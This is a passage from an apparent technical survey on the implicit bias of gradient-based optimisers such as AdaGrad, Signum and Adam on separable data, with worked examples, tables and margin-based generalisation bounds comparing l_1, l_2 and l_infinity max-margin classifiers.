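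They could calculate these margins exactly because AdaBoost had settled into a cycle, as it did in almost all their trials on small random problems. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012), in *Open Problem*, asked whether AdaBoost always cycles. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gave a computer-assisted counterexample that combines two small AdaBoost problems. Analysing cycles therefore can't determine AdaBoost's margin on every dataset.

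### AdaGrad's permanent scaling

AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size, based on the gradients that weight has received so far:

w_i ← w_i − η g_i / √G_i,

where G_i is the sum of the squares of all the partial derivatives for weight i, including the current one. Its first step is a step of sign descent, because √G_i is then just |g_i|.

If G_i grew without limit, the late gradients would eventually outweigh the early ones. But on separable data with exponential loss the gradients shrink so quickly that G_i stays finite. Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for suitably limited step sizes and starting values. Each √G_i therefore settles at a constant h_i, to which the early gradients may have contributed most. From then on, AdaGrad is nearly gradient descent with a fixed scaling of each weight, which is steepest descent under the norm

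(h_1 w_1² + … + h_d w_d²)^(1/2).

The algorithm moves towards the maximum-margin classifier for this norm, so its limit depends on the starting point and the step size.

When training on the two points starts at zero with η = 1, the first gradient is −(5, 3) and the first step goes to (1, 1), where both entries of the gradient are already below 0.11 in magnitude. The first gradient therefore determines almost all of the scaling, with h_1 ≈ 5 and h_2 ≈ 3. Under the resulting norm, the max-margin direction is (1, 3), which is also coordinate descent's limit. With η = 0.1 instead, later gradients contribute more to the scaling, and b/a tends to a value between 2.6 and 2.7. Starting at (1, 1) with η = 1 gives a first gradient of −(0.077, 0.106), and b/a tends to about 1.44. The third classifier labels the input (3, −2) as +1 and the first two label it −1, although all three runs used the same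 data, loss and algorithm.

Gradient descent would approach b/a = 2 from both starts with any sufficiently small step size. Adam divides by a running average in which old gradients fade, so unlike AdaGrad, it does not keep a permanent record of the first few steps.

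## Do mini-batches, momentum and Adam keep the same bias?

The guarantees so far assume that every step uses the gradient over the whole training set. With millions of examples this takes too much computation, so practitioners compute each gradient on a mini-batch, a small group of examples, and call one full pass through the training set an epoch. Many also replace the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, called momentum, or use Adam, which divides that average by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Gradient descent still approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier with mini-batches and momentum, but Adam and steepest descent under other norms can lose their bias.

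### The average of the signs

If the training set splits into m mini-batches of equal size, their gradients average to the full gradient. Unnormalised l_2 steps are multiples of the gradient, so they average to the full step too. The signs of the mini-batch gradients, however, need not average to the sign of the full gradient. If one mini-batch holds the signed example (1, −0.5) and the other holds (−0.5, 1), the negative gradients of the exponential loss at w = 0 are the examples themselves. Their average is (0.25, 0.25), whose sign, (1, 1), is a direction that classifies both examples correctly. But the signs of the two separate negative gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to zero.

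Li and colleagues use this example to show that sign descent can fail completely on mini-batches. The gradient on a single data point is always a multiple of that point, and the loss affects only its length, not its sign. Every step therefore lies along (1, −1), so weights that start at zero stay on that line, where a positive score on one point means an equally negative score on the other. No choice of step sizes or ordering of the points leads to a correct classifier. Unnormalised sign descent also fails, because its steps differ only in length.

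Li and colleagues also prove a positive result without momentum, but it requires each mini-batch to hold more than two thirds of the training set. If the batches are equal in size, only the full batch meets this condition. The June 2026 revision states that the result is a guarantee for full-batch training, although the original version might look like a guarantee for large batches.

Normalisation causes a similar problem under l_2. On the points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), a normalised step on z1 alone has direction (4, 1) and length 1, however small the loss on z1 is. With slowly decaying step sizes and one example per step, each epoch moves the weights nearly equal distances along z1 and z2, so they approach the direction (1, 0.80) instead of (1, 2). The table gives the limit of b/a for weights (a, b) under three normalised methods. The last column is for a training set that contains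 z1 twice.

| Normalised method | Full batch | One example per step | One example per step, z1 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Sign descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating an example does not change any margin, so the full-batch limits stay the same. With one example per step, the limit depends on how often each example occurs, not on which examples are hardest. Sign descent avoids this dependence here only because every entry of z1 and z2 is positive, so every sign step is (1, 1).

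Li and colleagues prove a result of this kind for many classes, on data where each input is a positive multiple of a basis vector belonging to its class. On this data, the limits of sign descent and normalised gradient descent depend only on the number of examples in each class. The lengths of the inputs have no effect, although they help determine the full-batch max-margin classifier. Li and colleagues chose the dataset to make the calculation possible. On other data, the same methods may not even separate the classes, as the two-example case shows.

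Ordinary, unnormalised gradient descent has neither problem. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2019) proved that it approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier for any batch size if the fixed step size is small enough. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to momentum, with or without mini-batches. Momentum spreads each gradient over many later steps, but the gradient's coefficients in those steps add up to 1, so in the long run it contributes as much as it would have without momentum. In the full-batch case, the classifier's weights still grow like log t. The limit on the step size is the same as for gradient descent, and the momentum parameter can be any value from 0 up to but not including 1.

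### What momentum restores

For other norms, momentum does more than delay the gradients. It replaces the mini-batch gradient g_t with

M_t = βM_(t−1) + (1 − β)g_t,

where β is the momentum parameter, and the optimiser takes its steepest-descent step for M_t. Under l_infinity, this method is called Signum. When β is close to 1, all the mini-batches of the last epoch have nearly equal weight in M_t, so M_t is close to the full gradient. The optimiser now averages before taking the sign instead of afterwards.

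In the two-example case, suppose the examples alternate and the steps are short, so that the two losses stay nearly equal. After the first few steps, the negative of M_t just after the example (−0.5, 1) is proportional to

(β − 0.5, 1 − 0.5β).

Both entries are positive if β is above 0.5. After the other example the entries are swapped, so the same condition applies. With β = 0.9, Signum therefore eventually steps along (1, 1), the same direction as with the full gradient.

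For general data, Li and colleagues prove that momentum brings the margin to at least

ρ = γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R

in the long run, if ρ is positive. Here γ is the largest margin in the optimiser's norm, m is the number of mini-batches per epoch and R is the largest l_1 norm of any input. The result holds for every l_p norm, with the examples reshuffled at random in each epoch and step sizes that decay like t^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1. The gap between γ and ρ vanishes for the full batch, where m = 1, or as β tends to 1.

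The guarantee is demanding because the gap grows with the cube of m. Li and colleagues define the margin as the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the two examples above have γ = 1 and R = 1.5. The guaranteed margin is then 1 − 18(1 − β), which is negative at β = 0.9 and 0.82 at β = 0.99. With 1,000 examples, one example per step and γ = 0.1R, the guaranteed margin is positive only if 1 − β is below 5 × 10^(−11). At that threshold, the average extends over about 20 million epochs.

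In practice, much less momentum can be enough than the theorem requires. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 200 random examples from 10 classes for 20,000 steps, with ten mini-batches per epoch. Without momentum, normalised gradient descent did not approach the l_2 max-margin classifier. With β = 0.5 it came closer, and with β = 0.99 it converged. Yet for m = 10 and β = 0.99, the formula gives a gap of 19.8R. No margin can exceed 2R, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this run. The formula shows the direction in which batch size and momentum act, but it is a poor guide to how much momentum a particular dataset needs.

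Momentum also slows the proven approach to ρ. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t and n examples, the margin falls short of ρ by at most a constant times

(m/(1 − β)) (n + log t)/√t.

The momentum average M_t includes old gradients, so a steepest-descent step computed from it lowers the current loss less than one computed from the current full gradient, although averaging usually speeds up optimisation.

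This bound has no factor of d, the number of entries in each input. An earlier full-batch bound by Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis had one because it controlled the change in the gradient entry by entry. Li and colleagues removed it by bounding the l_1 norm of the whole change. The constants still depend on R, however, and the l_1 norm of an input with many nonzero entries usually grows with d.

### Correcting the mini-batch gradient

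Variance reduction removes the gap altogether. At the start of each epoch, the optimiser stores the current weights w̃ and computes the full gradient there. For each mini-batch B, it then uses

∇L_B(w) − ∇L_B(w̃) + ∇L(w̃).

The first two terms measure how much the mini-batch's gradient has changed since the start of the epoch, when the weights were w̃, and the third is the full gradient at w̃. On the first step of an epoch, w equals w̃, so the estimate is exactly the full gradient. Later in the epoch it has a small error, but as the step sizes shrink, the weights move less within each epoch and the error becomes small even relative to the shrinking gradient.

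Li and colleagues prove that, with variance reduction, the margin tends to γ itself for any batch size, with or without momentum. The method needs one full gradient per epoch and two gradients per mini-batch, and its guaranteed convergence is slower. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the bound contains a factor of m^(5/2), which is about 316 for m = 10 mini-batches, and momentum multiplies this by 1/(1 − β). In their experiment, normalised gradient descent with variance reduction reached the max-margin classifier at all three momentum settings, including none.

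### Adam with one example per step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

M_t = β_1 M_(t−1) + (1 − β_1)g_t,

V_t = β_2 V_(t−1) + (1 − β_2)g_t².

It then takes the step

w_(t+1) = w_t − η_t M_t/(√V_t + ε),

where all operations apply to each weight separately and ε is the stability constant. (Many implementations also correct both averages for starting at zero.) With ε = β_1 = β_2 = 0, this is sign descent, because g/√(g²) is the sign of g.

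With the full gradient and ε = 0, Adam behaves much like sign descent for other values of β_1 and β_2 too. When the steps are short, the gradient changes little over the span of the averages, so M_t is close to g_t and √V_t is close to |g_t|. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that the l_infinity margin then tends to its maximum. They assume that β_1 ≤ β_2, that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and that no partial derivative is zero at the starting point. For step sizes proportional to t^(−a), their bound on the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks fastest at a = 2/3, where it is of order (log t)/t^(1/3). At a = 1 the bound shrinks only as 1/log t.

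Mini-batches break this resemblance because V_t then averages the squares of separate mini-batch gradients. For a weight whose gradient differs between mini-batches, this average is larger than the square of the mean gradient, so Adam moves that weight less. Suppose two examples have partial derivatives 3 and −1 for one weight, and 1 and 1 for another. Both averages are 1, so full-batch Adam moves both weights equally. With one example per step and both β_1 and β_2 close to 1, √V_t is about √5 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so the first moves about 0.45 times as far.

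Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found data on which this gives Adam the bias of gradient descent. In each of their examples, all entries have the same absolute value, as in

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4).

The squared gradient on any one example is then the same for every weight, and so is V_t. Dividing by √V_t therefore rescales the step without changing its direction. They prove that one-sample Adam with ε = 0 approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier on such data if the loss tends to zero and the step sizes decay like t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1. Full-batch Adam approaches the l_infinity max-margin classifier on the same data.

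Their theorem as printed allows any β_1 and β_2 with 0 ≤ β_1 ≤ β_2 < 1, but it is false when both are zero. Adam is then sign descent without momentum, and each step on an example of this kind is the example scaled to a fixed length. On the four examples, these steps sum to a vector along (2, 1, 1, −1), which classifies every example correctly but is not the l_2 solution. The proof needs β_2 to be positive so that V_t retains a contribution from every example and the steps on an easy example shrink relative to its neighbours' gradients.

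On general data, the limit depends on the examples in a more complicated way. When β_2 is close to 1, the total step over an epoch is nearly proportional to

−Σ g_i / √(Σ g_i²),

where g_i is the gradient on example i. If one example eventually has a lower score than all the others, its gradient dominates both sums, the step becomes the sign of that example, and Adam approaches the l_infinity max-margin classifier. This happens on z1 and z2, where z2 is the only support vector of the direction (1, 1). With several support vectors, their relative weights affect the scaling of each coordinate, and the scaling in turn affects which classifier has those support vectors. Baek and colleagues describe the limit as a point where the two are consistent, assuming that the weights and the steps converge in direction.

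They tested this description on 10 random points with 50 inputs each. One-sample Adam with β_2 = 0.95 approached the predicted direction, which differed from both max-margin classifiers but was closer to the l_2 one. Changing β_1 did not affect the limit, but lowering β_2 to 0.5 or 0.1 moved it away from the prediction. As the batch size rose from 1 to 10, the limit moved gradually towards the l_infinity classifier. No theorem yet describes the intermediate batch sizes.

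### Why Signum and Adam differ

Baek and colleagues also prove that Signum can keep its l_infinity bias at any batch size. For any δ > 0, the l_infinity margin comes within δ of its maximum if β is close enough to 1. In their experiment with the same 10 random points, β = 0.99 was enough for batches of 5, 2 and 1, but smaller values of β failed on small batches.

This agrees with the result of Li and colleagues, who reshuffle the mini-batches at random in every epoch, whereas Baek and colleagues use the same order each time. With m mini-batches in a fixed order, any m consecutive steps include each one exactly once. After reshuffling, the same mini-batch can come last in one epoch and first in the next, which makes the average less balanced. This probably explains part of the difference in the required momentum, since the gap in Baek and colleagues' guarantee grows with the square of m instead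 of the cube. Baek and colleagues cover only Signum and give no rate, while Li and colleagues cover every l_p norm and give explicit rates.

The result for Adam does not contradict either guarantee, because Adam divides by √V_t instead of taking the steepest-descent step for M_t. The next table compares the limits of three methods on the four examples above, all with one example per step and ε = 0.

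| Method | Limit direction | l_2 margin | l_infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent without momentum | (2, 1, 1, −1) | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Adam with β_2 above zero | (19, 13, 11, 5) | 1.85 | 2.53 |
| Signum as β tends to 1 | (1, 1, c, 1 − c), with c from 7/8 to 1 | 1.73 to 1.80 | 3.00 |

Sign descent maximises neither the l_infinity margin nor the l_2 margin here. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign gives the largest l_infinity margin, and Adam's division by √V_t gives the largest l_2 margin. More than one solution reaches the largest l_infinity margin on this data, so Signum's guarantee determines the margin but not the value of c.

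### When gradients fall below the stability constant

The default value of ε is 10^(−8), and its original purpose was to prevent division by zero. Without the running averages, Adam's step for one weight is proportional to

g/(|g| + ε).

When a partial derivative g has size 100ε, Adam moves that coordinate by 0.99η, almost a full sign step. It moves the coordinate by 0.5η when |g| = ε, and by 0.0099η when |g| = 0.01ε, which is almost η|g|/ε. Once every partial derivative is far below ε, Adam is nearly gradient descent with step size η/ε.

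On separable data the gradient tends to zero, so any fixed positive ε eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update. Wang, Meng and colleagues proved that full-batch Adam with positive ε and a small enough fixed step size approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier. They proved the same for mini-batches if β_1 = 0 and the step sizes decay like 1/√t. The case of mini-batch Adam with momentum remains open in their work. Full-batch Adam therefore approaches the l_infinity max-margin classifier when ε = 0 and the l_2 one for every positive ε.

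Zhang and colleagues argue that ε = 0 models practice better because people seldom train long enough for V_t to approach 10^(−8). The position of ε in the formula matters for this argument. Both they and Wang, Meng and colleagues write the denominator as √(V_t + ε), so ε = 10^(−8) becomes significant when the gradient falls to about 10^(−4), which is not especially small. PyTorch, a widely used software library, adds ε outside the square root, so the same ε becomes significant only when the gradient falls to about 10^(−8).

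### How long the change takes

Fan and Szepesvári work out the timing for full-batch Adam with ε outside the root and the logistic loss. They find that the steps stop resembling sign descent and start to resemble gradient descent long before the classifier itself moves towards the l_2 solution.

Let γ be the largest l_infinity margin. While Adam resembles sign descent, each unit of cumulative step size divides the loss, and with it the gradient, by about e^γ. Bringing the gradient down to ε therefore takes a cumulative step size of about

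(1/γ) log(1/ε).

By then, the largest weight is also about this size, and the weights point almost in the l_infinity max-margin direction. To turn them by a fixed angle, the later steps must move them a distance comparable to their current norm. But Adam is now close to gradient descent, which moves them a distance that grows only logarithmically with the cumulative step size. The cumulative step size must therefore reach some power of 1/ε before the direction changes much.

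The number of steps this takes depends on how the step sizes decay. For η_t = η_0(t + 1)^(−a), Fan and Szepesvári prove the following dependence on ε as it tends to zero. Here c stands for positive quantities that stay bounded above and away from zero. The last column gives the time to reach a fixed l_2 margin that is below the maximum but larger than the l_2 margin of any l_infinity max-margin classifier.

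| Decay | Steps until updates resemble gradient descent | Steps until the classifier reaches the l_2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 < a < 1 | of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)) | ε^(−c/(1−a)) |
| a = 1 | about ε^(−1/(η_0γ)) | exp(ε^(−c)) |

These times can be very far apart in the two-point example. With the exponential loss, ε = 10^(−8), step sizes of 0.1/√t, no running averages and a start from zero, Adam's gradient falls to about the size of ε after 1,000 steps, when the weights are near (6.1, 6.2). The steps then turn towards (1, 2), but the label of the input (3, −2) changes only when b/a passes 1.5, which takes about 10^27 steps. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1/34 needed 1.3 million. Adam takes longer because it has already built up a long weight vector in another direction. If its step sizes decay like 0.1/t, the gradient takes about 10^27 steps just to fall to the size of ε.

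Fan and Szepesvári's experiments agree with this account. They ran Adam on eight random datasets with 64 examples and 128 inputs each, using step sizes proportional to 1/√t and values of ε from 10^(−4) to 10^(−11). The cumulative step size at the first event, multiplied by γ, grew by 1.036 for each unit increase in log(1/ε), close to the predicted 1. Shortly after this event at ε = 10^(−11), Adam's steps differed from exact gradient steps by only 6% of the gradient's length, but 83% of the gap in l_2 margin between the l_infinity and l_2 solutions remained.

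They also trained a small neural network with 128 hidden units to distinguish 50 images of the digit 3 from 50 of the digit 6. The exact largest margins are too hard to compute for such a network, so they compared Adam's l_2 margin with those that sign descent and gradient descent reached from the same starting weights. The table gives medians over eight runs, each of 100,000 steps. "Gap" means the share of the difference between the two reference margins that Adam had not closed.

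| ε | Steps to perfect training accuracy | Steps until updates resemble gradient descent | Gap at that step | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 8 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| 10^(−8) | 5 | 2,970 | 76.5% | 70.0% |
| 10^(−12) | 5 | 4,808 | 81.8% | 77.6% |

At the default ε, Adam's steps resembled those of gradient descent for 97% of the run, but they closed less than a tenth of the gap in that time. The percentages are rough because the step size was fixed, which the theorems do not cover, and the references come from single runs of other optimisers. The order of the two events is still clear at every ε.

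### Shrinking the constant during training

A fixed ε eventually exceeds the gradient, and ε = 0 never does. Between these cases, one can let ε shrink at a chosen rate. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, studied this for the step −η g/(|g| + ε), which is Adam without running averages, on the exponential loss. They set

ε_t = ε_0 e^(−κS_t),

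where S_t is the sum of the step sizes before step t and κ is a constant between 0 and γ.

Under sign descent the gradient shrinks like e^(−γS_t), faster than ε_t, so it soon falls to the size of ε_t. It cannot fall far below ε_t, because the steps would then become short and the gradient would shrink more slowly than ε_t. The gradient and ε_t therefore end up shrinking at the same rate, and the steps stay between a sign step and a gradient step.

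On the two points with κ = 4/3, the negative gradient settles at (0.5ε_t, ε_t). The step per unit of step size is then (1/3, 1/2), because 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This step raises the score on z2 by 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 4/3, so the gradient shrinks like e^(−4S_t/3), the same rate as ε_t. The limiting direction is (1, 1.5), so b/a is 1.5, halfway between its l_infinity and l_2 values.

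In general, Wang, Cao and colleagues prove that w_t/S_t converges to the vector u, with every entry strictly between −1 and 1, that minimises

Σ [−|u_j| − log(1 − |u_j|)]

subject to u·z_i ≥ κ for every example. When κ is small, the entries of u are small too, and the sum is close to ½‖u‖_2², so the direction of u approaches the l_2 max-margin classifier. As κ rises towards γ, the constraints force some entries towards ±1 and u approaches the set of l_infinity max-margin classifiers. On the two points, b/a falls continuously from 2 to 1, and the label of (3, −2) changes at κ = 4/3.

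The proof requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum and does not cover the logistic loss. The evidence so far is against Adam reaching the predicted limit. In the experiments, the mean distance from that limit at the end of training was 0.09 for the method without running averages and 0.84 for Adam. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore make no claim about Adam, though they do not rule out that some version of it follows the same path.

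They also measured the first of the two events under a fixed ε. The cumulative step size needed to bring the gradient down to ε grew in proportion to log(1/ε), with a slope between 0.985 and 0.994 times the predicted 1/γ. They could not prove this law, but two months later Fan and Szepesvári proved it for Adam with the logistic loss and step sizes that decay with a between 1/3 and 1.

### Which limit describes a real training run?

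For full-batch Adam with a small ε, the l_infinity limit better describes any run of practical length. Zhang and colleagues conclude this because they expect the gradient to stay above ε, but it holds even when the gradient falls below ε. That drop changes how the steps behave after about 1,000 iterations in the two-point example and about 3,000 in the digit experiment, which practical runs can easily reach. The classifier then turns so slowly that it keeps its earlier direction.

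This argument weakens when ε is large relative to the gradients. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 has no effect on Adam when ε = 0, but when ε is positive it has the same effect as dividing ε by 1,000. Whether ε is large can also differ between weights. A weight whose input is nearly always zero tends to have a small partial derivative, so it can switch to gradient-like steps long before the others.

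Adam's l_infinity limit is doubtful with small mini-batches, whatever the value of ε. Baek and colleagues set ε = 0 and still found that one-sample Adam reaches the l_2 classifier on some data and neither classifier on other data. They suggest that losing the l_infinity bias may help explain why Adam's advantage over gradient descent shrinks with smaller batches in language-model training. This is a conjecture, because their evidence comes from linear classifiers on a few examples.

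None of these theorems covers Adam with mini-batches, both running averages and a positive ε, which is the combination most practitioners use. Fan and Szepesvári's transition times assume the full gradient, and Baek and colleagues' description of the limit on general data assumes one example per step and β_2 close to 1. The batch size is probably the first thing to check when predicting which classifier such a run returns, since it can change Adam's direction from the start of training, while ε affects the direction only after the gradients have become small.

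## Which norm classifies new data best?

Every max-margin classifier labels the training examples correctly, so the norms cannot be ranked from the training data alone. They have to be compared by test error, the chance of mislabelling a new example from the same source. On the points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), coordinate descent and sign descent give the input (3, −2) different labels, and either could be right, because two points do not determine the rule behind the labels. Which norm is better depends on the kind of data. As a rough guide, the l_p norm helps when the true classifier has a small l_p norm and the inputs are small in the dual norm, l_q.

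### Fitting random labels

The usual way to make this guide precise starts by asking how well a set of classifiers could fit labels that carry no information. Give each of the n training inputs a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of the set is the best agreement with these signs that any of its members achieves, averaged over all choices of signs:

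E [ max over w of (1/n) Σ σ_i (w·x_i) ].

If the complexity is high, the set contains a good fit to almost any labelling, so a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on new data.

For the set of all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the maximum has an exact form. The sum equals w·(Σ σ_i x_i), and by the definition of the dual norm its largest value is W‖Σ σ_i x_i‖_q. The complexity is therefore

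(W/n) E ‖σ_1 x_1 + … + σ_n x_n‖_q.

For z1 and z2, the signed sum is (5, 3) or (3, −1), up to an overall sign. With W = 1, the complexity is 2 under l_1, 2.25 under l_2 and 3 under l_infinity. The l_infinity set can fit random labels best, but it also allows the largest margin on the real ones, so the norms should be compared by their complexity relative to the margin.

### A margin bound

Tsilivis and colleagues use a standard theorem that relates complexity to test error. Choose W and a score ρ > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W satisfies

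test error ≤ average ramp loss + (2/ρ) × complexity + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The ramp loss of a training example is 0 if its score is at least ρ, 1 if its score is zero or negative, and falls linearly in between.

Now suppose that some true classifier w* gives every possible example a score of at least 1. It is then a candidate in the search for the shortest separator, so the max-margin classifier, scaled to have a smallest score of 1, cannot be longer than w*. With W = ‖w*‖_p and ρ = 1, the ramp loss is zero and the bound becomes

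test error ≤ (2‖w*‖_p/n) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖_q + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Tsilivis and colleagues' version of the bound does not require w* to have scores of at least 1. The bound needs some such condition to hold in general, because shrinking all the inputs would otherwise lower it without changing any prediction.

It remains to estimate the norm of the random sum. Under l_2, the cross terms between different inputs average to zero, so the expected length is at most √n times the length of the longest input. For p = 1 we need the l_infinity norm, which is the largest of 2d sums (one for each entry and one for its negative). Taking the largest of so many costs an extra factor of √(2 log(2d)). The first term of the bound is then at most 2/√n multiplied by

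- ‖w*‖_1 · max‖x_i‖_∞ · √(2 log(2d)) for p = 1;
- ‖w*‖_2 · max‖x_i‖_2 for p = 2.

An attacker who can alter the inputs adds a further term, which depends on the attacker's norm as well.

### Sparse and dense classifiers

Suppose inputs have 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, so every input has an l_infinity norm of 1 and an l_2 norm of 100. The true classifier could be sparse, with 10 weights of size 1 and the rest zero, or dense, with all its weights of size 1.

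For the sparse classifier, the l_1 factor is 10 × 1 × 4.45 ≈ 45 and the l_2 factor is √10 × 100 ≈ 316. For p = infinity, the dual norm adds up the absolute values of 10,000 sums of n random signs. Each sum has an average absolute value close to √(2n/π), so the factor is about 0.80 × 10,000 × ‖w*‖_∞.

| True classifier | l_1 factor | l_2 factor | l_infinity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weights of size 1 | 45 | 316 | 7,980 |
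| 10,000 weights of size 1 | 44,500 | 10,000 | 7,980 |

The order of the bounds reverses as the number of nonzero weights grows. With k nonzero weights of size 1, the l_1 factor is 4.45k and the l_2 factor is 100√k, so l_1 has the smallest bound up to about 500 nonzero weights. From there l_2 has the smallest bound up to about 6,400, and beyond that l_infinity does.

The number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of the factor. For the sparse classifier, with a million examples and δ = 0.01, the l_1 bound guarantees a test error below about 9.4%. The l_2 bound is 64%, which is worse than tossing a coin, and it would need about 50 times as many examples to match the l_1 guarantee.

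Sparse inputs favour l_2. If each input has only 10 nonzero features, still of size 1, its l_2 norm drops from 100 to √10 while its l_infinity norm stays at 1. The l_2 factor becomes 10 for the sparse classifier and 316 for the dense one, and the l_1 factors do not change. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse the same four combinations for general d. They expect l_1 to do clearly better only when the true classifier is sparse and the inputs are dense, and l_2 to do clearly better when the classifier is dense and the inputs are sparse. In the other two cases, the bounds differ only by a factor that grows like √(log d).

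### What the bounds leave undecided

A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The complexity term covers every classifier of the given length, including the worst, and the max-margin classifier is only one of them. If one method has an error bound of 9% and another has a bound of 64%, the second may still have the lower error.

The dense row of the table shows how loose the bounds can be. With a million examples, all three exceed 1, even though a linear classifier trained on 100 noise-free examples per weight should make few errors whichever norm is used.

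Without knowing w*, one can still compute each norm's margin on the training data and choose the norm with the best ratio of margin to complexity, but this also relies on a loose bound. Schapire and colleagues, who introduced the margin explanation of boosting in 1998, already called for more precise bounds, and the statistician Leo Breiman soon disputed the explanation with extensive simulations.

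The classifier that does best on new data may not have the largest margin in any norm. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares the l_2 max-margin classifier with the one at which the loss has the least curvature, which large steps tend to favour. In a toy problem with two training examples, the low-curvature classifier had a much smaller expected test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls margin theory an important clue to generalisation but not a complete explanation.

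### Exact errors when features and examples grow together

Determining which norm is best for a given kind of data requires knowing the test error itself. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) calculated this error for l_2 in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*. In their model, the inputs x are Gaussian and the chance of a positive label depends on w*·x. The number of features d and the number of examples n both go to infinity with a fixed ratio d/n. Above a threshold ratio, the data become separable, and both the largest margin and the test error of the max-margin classifier converge to values given by a small set of equations. In simulations with 800 features, the averages over 20 datasets matched these values closely.

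In the simplest version, all features are independent with the same variance. Raising d/n then increases both the margin and the test error, which approaches 50%. When features far outnumber examples, the signed examples are nearly at right angles and each has length about √d. Their average, which has length about √(d/n), is then close to the point of their convex hull nearest the origin. The margin is therefore about √(d/n) whatever the labels are, so a large margin carries almost no information about them.

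The same reasoning gives the test error. If the labels are noise-free, the average has a component of about 0.80 along w* and a length of √(d/n) in all other directions combined. With 100 times as many features as examples, the cosine of the angle between the classifier and w* is about 0.08, so the test error is about 47%.

The margin bound does not predict any of this. For these inputs, the ratio of complexity to margin is √(d/n) divided by the margin. Montanari and colleagues plotted this ratio without its constant factor, and it never fell below 1. It also moved in the wrong direction, falling as the true error rose.

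Adding features can help if they carry information that the classifier would otherwise lack. Montanari and colleagues also studied a case where the labels depend equally on 800 features. They trained a classifier on 400 examples, using only the first d features. As d grew, the test error fell until d reached 800 and then rose, while the margin increased throughout.

Liang and Sur (2020), in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, derived the corresponding formulas for l_1 and then for every p from 1 to 2. They assume independent Gaussian features whose variances may differ, and they extend the l_1 result to some correlated features. With 400 examples and up to six times as many features, the predicted errors again agreed closely with simulations. The classical margin bound on the error was above 50% for every ratio of features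 to examples they plotted, even without its logarithmic factors.

Liang and Sur conclude that the l_1 margin is the key quantity behind the test error of boosting, because the exact formula for the error depends on it. In the l_2 model, the margin and the other parameters also determine the error, but the margin and the error rise together, so this kind of dependence does not imply that a larger margin gives a smaller error.

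For p between 1 and 2, the formulas can be used to compare norms exactly, given d/n, the noise and the distribution of the true weights. But they require every true weight to be of order 1/√d, so that no small group of features dominates. They therefore don't cover the case that should suit l_1 best, where only ten of thousands of features are relevant.

They also stop at p = 2, though Liang and Sur think larger values may be feasible under a stronger assumption. For regression, *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) gives an exact description for l_infinity, in which each learned weight behaves like the true weight plus Gaussian noise, capped at a common maximum size. The cap can remove part of the signal if a few true weights are much larger than the rest, which fits the idea that l_infinity suits dense classifiers. The formula does not give the error of an l_infinity max-margin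 classifier, whose scores only have to exceed 1, not match a target.

### Sparse classifiers and the l_1 margin

Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, studied the sparse case directly. Their inputs have independent standard Gaussian features, and only a few of these affect the label. The number of features can be far larger than the number of examples. Scale the true classifier to Euclidean length 1. Without label noise, the test error of the l_1 max-margin classifier is then of order

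(‖w*‖_1²/n)^(1/3),

apart from a factor that depends weakly on the logarithm of d. If k features matter equally, ‖w*‖_1² = k and the error is of order (k/n)^(1/3).

This is far better than the l_2 classifier, whose error approaches 50% when features greatly outnumber examples. The l_2 classifier cannot benefit from sparsity here, because rotating w* does not change the problem under l_2.

The error of the l_1 max-margin classifier still falls surprisingly slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many examples. Other methods designed for sparse classifiers achieve an error of order k(log d)/n, so they need only twice as many. Earlier work had proved the (‖w*‖_1²/n)^(1/3) rate as an upper bound for classifiers that need not be sparse. Stojanovic and colleagues added a matching lower bound for sparse ones, so sparsity improves the l_1 max-margin classifier's error by at most a logarithmic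 factor.

The trouble comes from examples close to the true boundary. A Gaussian score w*·x has size below t with probability of about 0.8t, so the smallest of n such scores is of order 1/n. The margin of w* is therefore tiny, and the optimiser can find a much larger one by putting weight on irrelevant features that happen to raise the lowest scores. (Stojanovic and colleagues give the margin of w* as of order 1/√n. The true value is smaller, which only strengthens their explanation.)

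A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Let the classifier be a·w* plus some weights on irrelevant features, and require every score to be at least 1. About n/a examples have a·w*·x below 1, and the irrelevant weights have to make up the difference. The average of m random inputs has entries of size about 1/√m, so by the convex-hull bound no l_1 margin on them is much larger than 1/√m. Raising m scores by 1 therefore takes an l_1 length of about √m. The total length is about

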